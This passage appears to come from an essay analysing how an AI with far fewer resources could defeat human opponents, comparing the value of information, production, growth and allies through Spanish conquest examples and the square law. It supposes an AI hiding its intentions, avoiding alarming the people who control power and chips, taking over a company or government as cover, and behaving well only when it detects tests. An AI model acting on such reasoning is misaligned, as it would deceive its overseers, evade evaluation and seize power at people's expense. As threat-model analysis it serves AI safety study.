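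The successes are also a biased sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida and marched about 300 men inland, and only four survived.

Information did help the conquerors, though in small amounts. Cortés learned through his interpreter Malintzin that many peoples under Aztec rule resented it, so he knew where to look for allies. Pizarro knew how Cortés had used a captured emperor, while Atahualpa had probably never heard of Cortés. These facts were valuable because they were about the other side's political divisions and methods that had worked before, and because the opponent was slow to learn the equivalent facts about Spain.

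### Would data or production do more of the work?

Suppose an AI controls forces one hundredth the size of its opponents' and has to fight them openly. Under the square law, it would need weapons 10,000 times as effective to win by quality alone. To win by information alone, with equally good weapons, it would have to catch its opponents divided into 10,000 parts and fight them one at a time. Both look hopeless, even though the square law probably exaggerates the importance of numbers.

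Growth and allies would reduce the AI's disadvantage in size more directly than information would. If the AI doubled its resources every year while its opponents' grew by 3 percent, it would catch up in about seven years. If it persuaded a third of its opponents to change sides, its side would be about half as large as the remaining opposition, and it could win with weapons only four times as effective. Faster research would speed up its growth and improve its weapons. On these figures, data on opponents is a much weaker source of power than research, production or allies.

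Information would mainly help an AI survive long enough to grow. While it is still weak, the AI has to know what its opponents have noticed, which of them might help it, and what would alarm them. That is much less than detailed information on everyone, but a mistake could be fatal, because people who control the electricity and the chip factories could stop the AI's growth in its first year.

Production is also hard to hide. An economy that doubles every year needs power stations, mines and data centres, which satellites can photograph, and it needs workers until robots can replace them. An AI that took over an existing company or government would have less trouble hiding its intentions, because its construction would look normal.

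People could also have an unusual information advantage over an AI. They can run copies of it through thousands of invented situations and record everything the copies do. This advantage would shrink if the AI could tell tests from real situations and behaved well only in tests.
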